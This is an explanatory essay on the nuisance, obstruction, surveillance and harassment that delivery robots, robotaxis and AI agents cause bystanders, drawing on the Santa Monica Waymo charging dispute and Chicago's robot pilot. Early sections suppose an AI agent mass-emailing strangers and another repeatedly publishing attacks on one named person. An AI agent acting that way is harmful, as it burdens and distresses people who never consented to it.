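# Nuisance, obstruction and harassment by robots and AI agents, and their place in AI safety

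## The machines, the bystanders and the harms in question

Robots and AI agents can trouble people without injuring anyone. Delivery robots take up room on pavements, driverless cars make noise in residential streets, and software agents send unsolicited messages. Some of these machines also record passers-by, and some people respond by kicking the machines. Most of the harms are small, and they fall largely on people who aren't customers of the company responsible. Dealing with these harms is partly a job for street law and consumer protection. There is more disagreement about whether it is also a job for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm.

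In a typical case, a woman walking home at dinner time passes a restaurant where three delivery robots are waiting for orders. They fill the pavement, so she steps off the kerb, walks a few metres in the road and steps back up, which adds perhaps five seconds to her walk. The woman is invented, but in Lincoln Park, Chicago, several delivery robots have waited outside a restaurant at once and taken up "a lot of the sidewalk", according to Ethan Venzon in ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries*. Most of the subject's terms can be explained with this example, starting with the machine itself.

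### Robots and agents

Delivery robots, driverless cars and humanoids are examples of embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, give a somewhat stricter definition, which also requires the system to learn through perception and action. They place embodied AI in the overlap between classical robots, such as factory arms, which have bodies but little autonomy, and agentic AI, which has autonomy but often no body. They also concede that the phrase is partly marketing, used to set recent products apart from traditional robotics. The label hardly matters to passers-by, because a robot takes up the same space on the pavement whether or not it learns.

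An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, acting through tools such as email, a browser or a code repository. Suppose a small business owner types a one-sentence request asking an agent to find new customers. The agent searches for likely firms, collects addresses and emails two hundred strangers, who then have unwanted mail to delete. It later writes again to those who have not answered.

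The robot and the agent both act without a person approving each step. According to Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026), the delivery robots the company builds and runs cross roads more than 125,000 times a day without active human supervision. That is more than one crossing a second, and requiring staff to approve each one would remove most of the reason for having the robots. The same is true of an agent's emails. A mistake can therefore reach people outside the company before anyone inside has seen it, and the first person to notice may well be a stranger.

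Robots and AI agents differ in weight and location. Avride says the delivery robots it runs in Philadelphia weigh about 150 pounds (68 kg) each, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026). People have to walk round them. But a robot can bother only people near it, and they can see what is bothering them. An agent weighs nothing, and whoever runs it can start a thousand copies almost as easily as one. Each copy can write faster than a person can read. The people it writes to may live on another continent and may not realise that the sender is software.

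This contrast has exceptions, because robots in a fleet can also go wrong together. On 31 August 2026 a woman out on a run filmed a cluster of robots on a Chicago pavement. Coco, which operates them, blamed a deployment error that made several robots reroute at once as they left their station, and apologised for the inconvenience, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

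### How many there are

The fleets have grown quickly, though many of the published figures come from the companies and need some care. In April 2026 Starship reported more than 3,000 robots at around 300 locations in eight countries, and 10 million deliveries since it began. In May Serve Robotics (2026), an American competitor, reported about 2,000 robots deployed, but its accounts show that an average of only 812 were making deliveries each day in the first quarter, up from 73 a year earlier. The 812 includes indoor robots, which Serve acquired when it bought a maker of hospital robots, so the number a pedestrian might meet is lower.

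Where the robots go matters as well as how many there are. King (2026) reported in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* that in June 2026 Starship was about to move 1,200 robots from more than 60 American university campuses into cities. Many people near a robot on campus are students who might order from it. Starship cites a 97% approval rate among students, but this is weak evidence of how people will feel about the robots on a crowded shopping street, where few of them are customers.

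Robotaxis, which are driverless cars that sell rides, operate on a larger scale. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market, had opened its service in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It had roughly 4,000 cars in October. It wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which repeats a report by the news site Semafor that cited unnamed people. The firmest number is from California's regulator, which recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, or about 51,000 a day. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) adds that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives there carry no passenger. Some of those miles are needed to reach the next customer, but people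 who live on the route hear as much noise from an empty car as from a full one.

AI agents have no comparable count. There is no fleet to inspect, and a person can start fifty copies on a rented server and stop them an hour later, so anyone counting the agents in use would first have to define "in use".

### Users, operators, developers and bystanders

Nearly every case involves four roles. The user is the person who wants the service, such as the diner waiting at home for a meal. The developer builds the machine or the model, and the operator is the person or company that deploys it and sets its task. Starship is both developer and operator of its robots. With AI agents, the developer is often a large company, while the operator may be one individual who is also the user. A bystander is anyone the system affects who is neither its user nor its operator, such as the woman who stepped into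 the road.

Much thinking about product safety starts from the user, who has a contract, a receipt and the option of going elsewhere. This leaves out many of the people who meet robots in public. Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues, who are studying Starship's first unaccompanied fleet in Stockholm, note in *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* (2026) that customers may be only a subset of the people who encounter the robots. The rest gave no consent, and pedestrians who dislike the robots can't opt out as customers can, because they still have to get to work.

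Sometimes even the local authority has not agreed to the robots. *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements* (2026), by the British walking charity Living Streets, reports that Starship set up a robot hub at a scout hut in Sheffield without notifying residents, ward councillors or the council's transport and planning officers. The council's electoral manager found it by accident while checking the building's access as a polling station, and the council then opened a planning enforcement investigation. Living Streets is campaigning against the robots and wants the government not to legalise them, so this is an opponent's account.

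Bystanders also gain little, though they may benefit from lighter traffic if robots replace delivery cars. Participants in the Stockholm project raised this possibility but did not yet know whether it would happen. A bystander may also be a customer at other times. But the benefits go first to the customer and the company, while bystanders give up space on the pavement whether or not traffic improves.

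It can also be hard to work out whom to complain to. In April 2026 an Avride robot on an Uber Eats delivery bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind at a Philadelphia street corner, then came at her once or twice more. She had only a scratch, but she decided to report it because she worried about children and older people. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the first person she reached at Uber did not seem to know that the robots were in the city. Avride offered to file a report with its insurer, although she was not making a claim. The state's consumer protection bureau sent her to the Philadelphia Parking Authority, which regulates Uber's cars but not the robots, and a dispatcher on the city's helpline suggested the police. She estimated that the effort took ten phone calls and half a day.

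A reporting system did exist. Pennsylvania's transport department governs these robots, and operators must tell it about an incident within 24 hours, which Avride did. The department also takes complaints from the public by email, and the robots carry a QR code and a phone number for Avride. But none of this helped someone who did not know which of several bodies was in charge. No federal body was responsible. The consumer product regulator suggested the road safety regulator, which replied that a pavement robot is not a motor vehicle. According to the state, hers was the first officially reported contact of its kind in Pennsylvania. Since Avride had arrived only in March, that could mean that such incidents are rare or that few people persist to a tenth call. Gordon-Washington suspects that people underreport them.

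### Severity and frequency

Severity and frequency help to compare a bump on a street corner with other things that machines do. Severity is how bad one event is for the person it happens to. Frequency is how often such events happen, measured per trip, per message or per person per year.

Severity and frequency are both harder to assess than they look. Severity depends on the person as much as on the machine. A robot that delays a jogger by five seconds may leave a wheelchair user stuck if there is no dropped kerb nearby, and it may stop a blind person whose guide dog has learned not to lead them into the road, as Living Streets points out. By May 2026, a petition against the Chicago robots had gathered more than 1,000 entries in its field for incidents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Working out how frequent incidents are would also require the number of trips, or of people who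 walked past without trouble. Avride told the newspaper that it has no publicly available data on incidents or complaints in its cities.

Put together, the two measures form a grid with four cells. An example of a severe and rare event comes from Tallinn. On 26 October 2026 a Starship robot entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light, and a city bus braked sharply and hit it. Standing passengers fell, and the transport company reported up to nine injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* (2026). Starship blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the signals lined up. For events that are severe and frequent, the familiar example is ordinary traffic with human drivers, which kills people every day. (Any single car trip is very unlikely to end that way, so the cell a harm lands in can depend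 on whether one counts by trip or by year.)

| | Rare | Frequent |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | A robot crosses on red in Tallinn and a bus hits it; up to nine passengers suffer injuries | Fatal crashes in ordinary human-driven traffic |
| **Slight** | A deployment error sends several robots onto one Chicago pavement at the same moment | Robots waiting for orders narrow the pavement outside a restaurant at dinner time |

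Blocked pavements, night-time noise and unwanted messages belong mainly in the slight and frequent cell. There is fairly good evidence that each event is usually slight, but their frequency is more of an inference from the size of the fleets. If one Starship road crossing in a thousand made somebody stop or step aside (an invented rate), about 125 people a day would be affected. The grid sorts events rather than machines, so robots on the same kind of errand, such as the one in Tallinn and those outside the restaurant, can cause events that belong in different cells.

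People disagree about whether AI safety should cover nuisance, obstruction and harassment by robots and AI agents. The safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish deal mainly with catastrophes. Critics of that focus want small harms included too, because they are numerous and affect people who had no say. Defenders reply that cities, courts and product regulators exist to deal with problems like blocked pavements, and that a safety team that takes them on has less time for disasters.

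### The harms themselves

Nuisance is interference with people's ordinary comfort or with their use of a home or public place, such as a driverless car beeping under a bedroom window at night. Obstruction is blocking or narrowing a route that someone is entitled to use, as happened to the woman outside the restaurant.

Pestering is unwanted contact that takes a person's time or attention but isn't meant to hurt them, such as the two hundred emails from the small business. Harassment is unwanted conduct aimed at a particular person that distresses, intimidates or degrades them, usually through repetition. An agent that kept publishing attacks on one named person would be harassing them, even if it sent far fewer messages than the business did.

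Covert surveillance is recording or tracking people who do not know it is happening, or who cannot tell what the operator keeps and who receives it. Perlo and colleagues argue that robots widen this problem because they move, carry many sensors and can observe people without informed consent in places that fixed cameras do not reach. The plaintiffs in two Chicago class actions accuse Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information, meaning measurements of the body that can identify someone, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* (2026). A robot outside a restaurant could obstruct people and record them at the same time.

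Robot abuse is the mistreatment of robots by people, including hitting, blocking, insulting or damaging them. Some researchers call it robot bullying. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that security cameras on a passing karaoke trolley recorded someone kicking over an Uber Eats robot around midnight, 18 days after the robots arrived in Philadelphia. Gordon-Washington also kicked a robot, by reflex, when it ran into her from behind. The definition covers both kicks, though only the first looks like vandalism.

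## Nuisance: noise, light and the loss of ordinary comfort

Public nuisance goes back to the start of the sixteenth century, when it was a criminal offence against the English crown, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2020. Public Nuisance* (2025), a model jury instruction. Nuisance law now also applies to driverless cars, which have kept people awake in Santa Monica and San Francisco. Over the centuries, courts have decided how much annoyance people should put up with from their neighbours, and those decisions are a good place to start when deciding how much they should put up with from machines.

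### The legal test

Under section 3479 of the California Civil Code (2009), a nuisance can be anything that is harmful to health, is "offensive to the senses", or obstructs the use of property in a way that interferes with "the comfortable enjoyment of life or property". Unlawfully blocking a public street also counts, so the section can cover both a car that beeps under a bedroom window and a robot that blocks the pavement.

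A nuisance is public if it affects a whole neighbourhood or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time, even if some suffer more than others. Every other nuisance is private, though the same noise can be both a public and a private nuisance. The difference affects who can sue. A city can bring a public nuisance case on behalf of its residents. A private person suing over a purely public nuisance generally has to show that they suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else. A person suing over a private nuisance needs a stake in the affected property, though renting it is enough.

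*On Being a Nuisance* (Goldberg, 2024) argues that private and public nuisance both consist of breaking a norm of reciprocity in a way that leaves a space unavailable or insecure for ordinary use. The norm is neighbourliness in private nuisance and a basic civic obligation in public nuisance. California courts, by contrast, have repeated a remark by the torts scholar William Prosser that the two share almost nothing except the word. Goldberg's account suits robots well, because one fleet can disturb people in their homes and also get in their way on the street.

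In California, an interference leads to liability only if it is both substantial and unreasonable. Courts there draw this test from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2021. Private Nuisance* (2025) explains that a substantial interference is one that causes "significant harm", judged by its effect on people of normal health and sensibilities in that community. An interference is unreasonable mainly if the harm outweighs the social value of what the defendant is doing. The defendant doesn't have to intend the harm, only the act that causes it. This matters for machines because robotaxi companies, for example, presumably don't intend to wake the neighbours.

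Courts can already treat a noise that returns every night differently from one that happened once, because they look at whether the interference is unreasonable in its "nature, duration or amount". The number of people affected helps to decide whether the nuisance is public, but a public nuisance must also cause significant harm. There is no formula for combining the number of people and the severity of the harm, so a judge or jury has to weigh them case by case.

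### Two charging lots in Santa Monica

Ferris (2026), in *Lawsuits fly in dispute over Waymo's Santa Monica charging station*, calls the Santa Monica dispute the first serious one over robotaxi charging. In November 2024 Waymo began charging cars at two lots on Broadway, next to blocks of flats. Voltera Power operates the chargers, and many of the cars come and go through an alley beside the flats.

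Residents complained about cars beeping as they reversed, humming motors, wheels clunking over manhole covers, and the clicks and swooshes of charging. There were as many as 58 cars at one site. The city wrote that neighbours were waking to "12, 24, 40, or even 85 consecutive beeps", according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*. Neighbours could also hear staff talking, and flashing headlights lit up nearby buildings.

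Evidence of the effects on individual residents comes mostly from sworn statements quoted in Fox LA's *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations* (2026). Paula Achter, 69, changed her sleeping habits and moved to a different part of her flat to work. She also believes the noise drove away the birds she used to hear in the morning, but that is a guess. Victoria Benchuk said the noise woke her autistic five-year-old son two to four nights a week, and that she often had to move him to the living room to settle him. Both women support the city's case, but Benchuk's statement includes how often the noise disturbed her household, a detail that is rare in such disputes.

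The city was slow to act. In April 2025, city officials told a local broadcaster that state agencies were responsible for noise, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo and Santa Monica Will Go to Court Over Public Nuisance Allegations*. Late on 2 November, dozens of cars queued along the full length of the alley, and attendants needed about 20 minutes to clear them. On 18 November, the city council voted 6-0 to demand that the lots close between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. By the end of the year, the city had received more than 40 complaints from at least 15 people.

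The two sides then tried to negotiate. In December the city sent Waymo ten demands as an alternative to closing, including switching off exterior lights during charging, letting in one car at a time and keeping cars from circulating nearby overnight. Romy Ganschow, who leads the case for the city, told The Samohi, a student newspaper, that Waymo considered it too burdensome to spread the cars over a wider area. Waymo sued on 17 December, asking a court to declare its operations lawful. The city sued a week later, asking the court to declare the lots a public nuisance and stop the overnight work.

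On 27 July 2026 Judge Bradley Phillips granted the city a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial. He found a reasonable probability that the city would prove its case, because the continual noise, lights and traffic interfered with residents' enjoyment of their homes. He accepted that there had been attempts to reduce the disturbance, but did not think they had worked well enough. He also concluded that residents would suffer more without the order than Waymo would with it. City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026) reports his point that the company could still offer rides at night, using cars it had charged and serviced by day.

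Waymo appealed and asked Phillips to suspend the order during the appeal, arguing that it was already affecting thousands of riders. He refused, noting that the request relied mainly on a statement by a marketing employee, which appeared to be hearsay (*Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging*, 2026). A week later, on 14 August, the Court of Appeal paused the injunction before the city had filed its response, and Waymo resumed operating around the clock.

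In September the appeal court extended the pause, leaving the injunction "stayed during the pendency of the appeal". Hall (2026) quotes this order in *Waymo Wins Appeal in Santa Monica Charging Facility Case* but writes that the court "overturned" the injunction. A stay only suspends an order, without deciding whether it was correct. Waymo could therefore use the lots at night again, but the appeal judges had not rejected Phillips's findings, and the nuisance claim still had to go to trial. Phillips's court had also set a conference for 23 October to review possible improvements at the lots.

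### Waymo's side

Waymo has a good argument about permission. In October 2023 the city issued permits for an automated charging site serving a fleet of driverless cars, and the permits stated that the site would operate 24 hours a day. Waymo also says that the city's transport department asked it to use the alley, and it cites a state law that limits local obstacles to electric vehicle charging. Waymo built the site relying on the permits, so it has some reason to feel wronged by the city's order to close it for seven hours a night.

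Permission does not settle the matter, however. Under section 3482 of the California Civil Code, nothing done under the "express authority of a statute" can be a nuisance, but courts read this narrowly. The legislature must have contemplated the very act that causes the injury. A city permit is not a statute, and a law that encourages charging does not obviously authorise a long series of beeps beside a bedroom in the middle of the night. (How the charging law applies to these lots is one of the points in dispute.)

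Waymo says it also hired more staff, put up barriers against noise and light, stopped vacuuming cars at night and cut the noise of the reversing beeps by more than 90%. A software update in December 2025 was meant to turn off lights during charging and reduce queues. According to Waymo's lawsuit, the city wrote in September 2025 that noise complaints had subsided, and never produced evidence that the lots broke its noise limits. If that is right, the city's case depends heavily on residents' accounts of what they experienced. Nuisance law allows this, because the test is how an ordinary person would react, but relying on them makes the size of the problem harder to check.

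American rules require electric cars to make a sound at low speeds, including in reverse, so that pedestrians can hear them coming. Waymo therefore could not silence the beeps entirely, and it consulted federal regulators to work out the quieter setting. But the cut of more than 90% suggests that the beeps had been much louder than safety required.

Waymo blames some of the trouble on residents who blocked its cars on purpose, a tactic they called "stacking". One protester told The Samohi that he stood in front of the cars or walked very slowly ahead of them, relying on their programming not to run him over. Waymo attributes about 15% of the reported congestion incidents to one resident, which leaves about 85% with some other cause. It later accused several of the city's witnesses of taking part in a wider campaign, which the city disputes.

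### The honking cars of San Francisco

In 2024 Waymo's cars began honking at each other in a San Francisco parking lot, waking people who lived nearby. Waymo had programmed the cars to honk to avoid collisions, according to the OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Noise Disturbance in San Francisco*, an AI-generated summary in a database that lists the episode as an AI incident. The company's early fixes didn't stop the noise, and it then promised a solution.

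The feature made sense on an ordinary street, where a honk can alert a human driver who is about to hit something. In the parking lot, the nearby cars had no drivers. They were also close together and moving in and out of spaces, so a rule that might rarely apply on the road could apply repeatedly. Testing one car would probably not have revealed the problem, since it takes at least two to trigger the honking.

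San Francisco is an easier case than Santa Monica because the honking there seems to have been useful to almost nobody, and a software change could end it without closing the lot. Charging cars at night in Santa Monica is useful to Waymo and its riders, so there is a benefit to weigh against the residents' sleep.

### Feinberg on offensive nuisance

The philosopher Joel Feinberg used nuisance law as a model for deciding when the state may forbid conduct that offends people without harming them. In *Offense to Others* (1985), he imagines a bus passenger who can't easily get off while other passengers do things that are revolting, or just noisy or smelly. Feinberg thinks that unpleasantness can be a reason for a ban, but that the state must first weigh how serious the offence is against how reasonable the conduct is.

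An offence is more serious if it is intense, if it lasts a long time and if most people would react in the same way. It is less serious if people can easily avoid it or have agreed to it. Feinberg also gives less weight to reactions that come from unusual sensitivity. On the other side, he asks how much the conduct matters to the person doing it and to society, and whether they could do it at another time or place. The character of the neighbourhood counts as well, and so does spite. (He gives special protection to free expression, but this is hardly relevant to a reversing car.)

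Much of this applies to Santa Monica. The residents are worse off than the bus passenger, who will eventually reach a stop, because they are already at home. Judge Phillips's point about charging by day is close to Feinberg's question about other times and places. The neighbourhood is harder to assess. The lots had belonged to car dealerships, so cars were nothing new there, but people live next to the lots and a dealership would normally be quiet at 3 a.m.

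Other parts of Feinberg's account fit less well. He distinguishes offence, an unpleasant state of mind, from harm, a setback to a person's interests. A child who wakes several nights a week has arguably been harmed, particularly as regular loss of sleep can affect health. If so, a test for offence understates the complaint. Spite helps to distinguish a neighbour who drums at midnight to annoy people from one who is practising for a concert, but it is less useful here because a fleet of cars has no spite and the people who run it probably have none either. Feinberg was also writing about criminal law, where the state needs a strong reason to punish someone. A court may need less reason to make a company move its charging to the daytime.

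### Balkin on algorithmic nuisance

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, extends the idea of nuisance to automated decisions. In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), he argues that companies have a duty to the public not to commit "algorithmic nuisance", meaning the use of algorithms in ways that unjustifiably push burdens onto other people. He is mainly thinking of programs that score or classify people. If a lender's program wrongly marks someone as a bad risk and other companies rely on the score, that person may be refused a loan, then a flat, and may never learn why. Balkin compares these burdens to pollution, which a factory releases onto people who have no dealings with it.

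He prefers nuisance to negligence as a model because a company can take reasonable care over each decision and still do a lot of harm to other people if it makes millions of them. The remedy may then be to make the company pay for that harm or reduce the activity. This model is helpful for thinking about robotaxis. One careful, quiet car passing a window doesn't bother anyone, but residents told The Samohi that more than 300 a day were passing through their neighbourhood, and better driving would not reduce that number.

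The honking episode also fits the new term fairly well, since a rule in the software produced the noise and strangers had to put up with it. The Santa Monica case fits only partly. Software helps decide when a car returns to charge and which route it takes, but it has nothing to do with staff chatting at night or a loose manhole cover. Ordinary nuisance law already covers all of these noises, whether or not an algorithm is involved, so the term adds little here. It is more useful for the cases Balkin had in mind, where the victims can't hear or see what is affecting them and have no property for a nuisance to interfere with.

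Stretching the word "nuisance" is also risky. Nuisance law works partly because the people affected can say what they heard and when, and a judge can order the noise to stop between certain hours. It is much less clear what a judge should order when someone complains that many small automated decisions have made their life worse.

### Hard cases

A single beep at night may well wake someone and so interfere with their comfort, but courts regard it as one of the trifling annoyances that people have to accept when they live near each other. One way to reconcile these two facts is to separate the harm from the legal responsibility for it, as a guide from the Wisconsin State Law Library does when it notes that there can be "a nuisance and yet no liability". On this view, the beep is a very slight nuisance for which nobody is liable. Eighty-five beeps in a row are more than a trifling annoyance,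 although no one can say exactly how many beeps it takes to reach that point.

Noise does not legally count as significant harm if it would not seriously disturb normal people in the area, even if an unusually sensitive neighbour finds it unbearable. This protects companies from having to plan for every possible reaction, but it could have left Benchuk's son without help if he had been the only person to wake up. The city had statements from 12 residents, so its case did not depend on him. The rule makes sense for deciding liability, but it is a poor way to measure harm, since a child who is more easily upset by noise suffers more from it.

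Someone who moves in after the noise begins may seem to have less reason to complain. Benchuk moved to her home in October 2024, just before the lots opened, but Feinberg would probably say that a tenant who arrived in 2026, after the dispute had been in the news, had accepted some of the noise. California law explicitly protects certain activities from newcomers' complaints. A farm that has operated for more than three years, and was not a nuisance when it began, generally doesn't become one because the area around it changes. People who buy property near an established shooting range can't sue over the noise unless the range's use has changed substantially. Legislators would have had little reason to write these exceptions if arriving second always defeated a claim, and neither covers robotaxi charging. Also, if newcomers could never complain, a company could secure a permanent right to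 make noise just by starting early, and tenants with little choice about where to live would have to put up with the noise.

The hardest case is a noise that prevents injuries. A reversing beep may save a pedestrian's life, and one life is worth a great deal of lost sleep. Waymo argues more broadly in its lawsuit that its cars crash at one-tenth the rate of human drivers. But neither the city nor the judge tried to take the cars off the road. The injunction covered two lots for seven hours a night, so the relevant benefit is whatever safety or service would be lost by charging the cars at another time or place. Likewise, the neighbours' sleep has to be weighed against the extra protection that a loud beep gives over a quiet one, in an alley where few people are walking at 3 a.m.

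## Obstruction: robots that block the pavement

A robot obstructs people when it blocks their way, so that they have to stop, squeeze past, step into the road or turn back. A robot waiting silently on a kerb ramp disturbs nobody's sleep, but it may leave a wheelchair user stuck in the road. This harm differs from that in Santa Monica, where neighbours lost comfort in their homes.

California's code counts unlawfully blocking a street as a kind of nuisance, but it helps to treat obstruction separately from nuisances such as noise because it needs different measurements. An obstruction complaint is about how much width the robot left on the pavement, for how long, and whether the person had another way round, while a noise complaint is mostly about how loud the noise was and at what hour.

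Obstruction also differs from collision, which requires contact. A robot in Philadelphia hit Li Gordon-Washington from behind without first blocking her way, and most people who walk round a waiting robot never touch it. Obstruction can lead to collision, however. CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* reports that Anthony Jonas turned a corner near his flat in Chicago, stumbled over a delivery robot and needed stitches after cutting his eyelid on its visibility flag.

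### Who has the right of way

Friends chatting outside a cinema also narrow the pavement, but few people would say they had wronged anyone. Some American laws treat robots similarly. By March 2021, ten states and Washington, D.C., had explicitly allowed delivery robots, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021). In D.C., a robot has the same rights of way and duties as a pedestrian, except that it must yield to traffic and not "unreasonably interfere" with it, under the D.C. Council's *Operation of a personal delivery device*. How far this protects people on foot depends on whether "traffic" includes them. A robot doesn't automatically break a rule like this by making somebody walk round it.

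Moe and Andrews, in *Make Room for Robots*, point out that right-of-way law assumes both parties are human. Two people who meet on a narrow pavement usually use a glance to work out who will yield. A statute can require a robot to yield without specifying how it should do so or how a pedestrian can tell that it is yielding.

Disabled people have a stronger claim to the pavement than the general right to walk there. Moe and Andrews note that the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main federal law against disability discrimination, already applies on public pavements, and that cities already require commercial permits for food carts and café tables there. The ADA matters here because a robot may leave a gap that is wide enough for most people but too narrow for someone in a wheelchair.

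Cities can add their own conditions. San Francisco requires a permit to run a delivery robot on a public pavement, and the regulations may cover accessibility, according to San Francisco Public Works. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021) classes a robot as "dwelling" if it stays inactive for up to an hour, and as "parked" after that. Time alone is a poor guide to obstruction, though. A robot that might stand against a wall for forty minutes without bothering anybody may make someone miss a safe crossing if it spends one minute on a kerb ramp.

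A draft international standard, ISO 4448, addresses obstruction more directly, with rules for robots to stand aside and keep a "shy distance" from people. It has no direct legal force in the United States, but Moe and Andrews suggest that cities could write its provisions into their permits.

### How robots end up in the way

Many obstructions result from a safety feature. A robot that cannot predict where people are going will often stop, because a stationary robot is unlikely to run into anyone, but it may then block their way.

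For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two floor-cleaning robots for six hours in a large European airport. They picked out 40 noteworthy episodes and then analysed 22 short clips in detail. In one clip, a robot is crossing a hall ahead of a couple and a mother with her child. It would probably have been out of their way if it had kept going, but it stops directly in front of them, and they stop too. After a few seconds they start to walk round it, but then the robot sets off into the mother's new path, so she has to pull her child along almost at a run.

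People can't tell whether a stopped robot is giving way to them or is stuck. Researchers call this the halting problem, a term from earlier work on driverless cars. If the person and the robot both wait, neither moves, and if both then set off at the same moment, they are in each other's way again. Two people meeting in a corridor can have the same problem, but they adjust continuously and can say "after you".

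The airport robots also failed to recognise what people were doing. One headed for the gap between the first and second people in a café queue. They moved apart to let it through, but it stayed where it was and eventually went round. Another time, a robot cleaned back and forth outside some busy toilets, came between travellers and their luggage, and finally stopped in front of the door. An adult would know not to stand there, but a machine that only maps obstacles may not distinguish that spot from any other piece of floor.

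Kerb ramps are a particular problem outdoors because wheelchair users and robots crossing at the same corner both need them. A robot waiting at the edge of the road for the lights to change blocks the ramp just when somebody else needs it. Narrow pavements make robots' other mistakes worse. Ainsley Harris, who walks in Lincoln Park with a pushchair, a dog and a child on a bike, at first found the robots "kind of cute" but soured on them as their numbers grew, according to WBEZ Chicago's *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026). Robots can also get stuck in snow and obstruct the pavement until a passer-by or the company frees them.

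Robots that share software can make the same mistake at once, as Coco's robots did in Chicago in August 2026. Moe and Andrews call this a monoculture problem, and their main example is the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when Waymo cars stalled across the city.

### The Chicago pilot

Chicago's council approved a trial of delivery robots in 2022. The transport department said it would assess whether they could safely replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", so the pilot was partly a test of obstruction. Coco got its licence in November 2024 and Serve launched in September 2025. By February 2026 each had about 50 robots, Coco's in and around the city centre and Serve's spread over 14 neighbourhoods. WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026) reports that Serve was sending out about 75 a day by March, so the combined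 total of 100 is approximate. A person always monitors each Coco robot remotely, while Serve's largely drive themselves and call on a person when necessary.

The companies hold "emerging business" permits, which let unusual businesses operate as an experiment for two years. The city normally intends not to renew these permits, but in May 2025 it proposed giving Coco another two years for more testing (McDevitt, 2025, *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit*). The pilot now ends after May 2027 unless the council acts.

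Josh Robertson, who lives in Lincoln Park, liked the robots until his family met one on the pavement and instinctively moved aside for it. In summer 2025 he started a petition to pause the programme until the city publishes its findings on safety and accessibility, holds a public hearing and sets clear rules. By 12 February 2026 it had more than 3,400 signatures. People had also used an optional field to submit about 850 incident reports.

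### What the 850 reports can show

CBS News reported in November 2025 that the most common theme in the responses was obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a pavement or crossing. Robertson said that the respondents included people who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches, and that some described collisions. The responses are reasonable evidence that obstructions and collisions happen in Chicago, and the city could use them to decide which corners to inspect.

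The petition's incident reports are poor evidence of how often robots block the pavement. No Sidewalk Bots' *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (2025) put the incident field on a page asking people to sign for a pause, so those who had no trouble with the robots had little reason to be there. The campaign also says that some people used the field to express worries about surveillance, so not every entry describes an incident, and several people might have reported the same event. But many people who had to step into the road will never have heard of the petition, so the true number of obstructions could be far higher than 850.

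The growth in reports is also hard to interpret. There were just over 350 on 8 December 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots*, so the total more than doubled in about two months. But the petition was in the news and gaining signatures, so the increase doesn't mean that robots were blocking people twice as often.

Coco and Serve themselves reported only a handful of safety incidents to the city in 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles of pavement, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, which reprints a Chicago Tribune article. Over the same distance, the petition's 350 early reports would come to about one every 85 miles, but the two sources count different things. The permits require companies to report injuries, and someone who steps off the kerb to get past a robot has no injury to report. Both records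 could be accurate if robots rarely hurt people but often get in their way.

One man, possibly Jonas, told the Tribune that he needed stitches and a tetanus shot after tripping over a Serve robot while running for a bus. Serve disputed this, saying that he "simply walked away" with no visible marks, though it processed a claim for him.

In December 2025 the city added a category for delivery robots to 311, its non-emergency line. This is an improvement because people can complain without supporting a campaign, but it still depends on them bothering to complain. The city also reviews monthly reports from both companies. Publishing those reports, along with the 311 complaints and the number of trips, would partly meet Robertson's demand for data. But to measure obstruction properly, somebody would have to stand on a selection of streets and count both the people who got past easily and those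 who did not.

A survey in the 1st Ward has a similar weakness, because people with strong feelings are more likely to answer it. According to Briefly's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*, it drew roughly 500 responses, and 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with letting the robots expand there. That percentage may not hold for the whole ward, but it was still hard for an alderman to ignore when deciding whether to invite more robots. Daniel La Spata refused the expansion but let Coco keep the small area it already served. By contrast, Bill Conway, whose ward had hosted the first robots, told Axios that his office had received only "a handful of questions", some of them about crowding. The robots may cause less trouble there, or people annoyed by them may not think to call their alderman.

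### The companies' replies

Coco and Serve say their robots travel at no more than 5 mph, slow down near pedestrians and follow the city's rules. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, says the company answers every email, and Coco offered to meet Robertson. The companies' main argument is that the robots take cars off the road. Alex Nelson, who manages Serve's Chicago fleet, asks people who don't want the robots whether they would accept the same burrito being delivered by car or truck.

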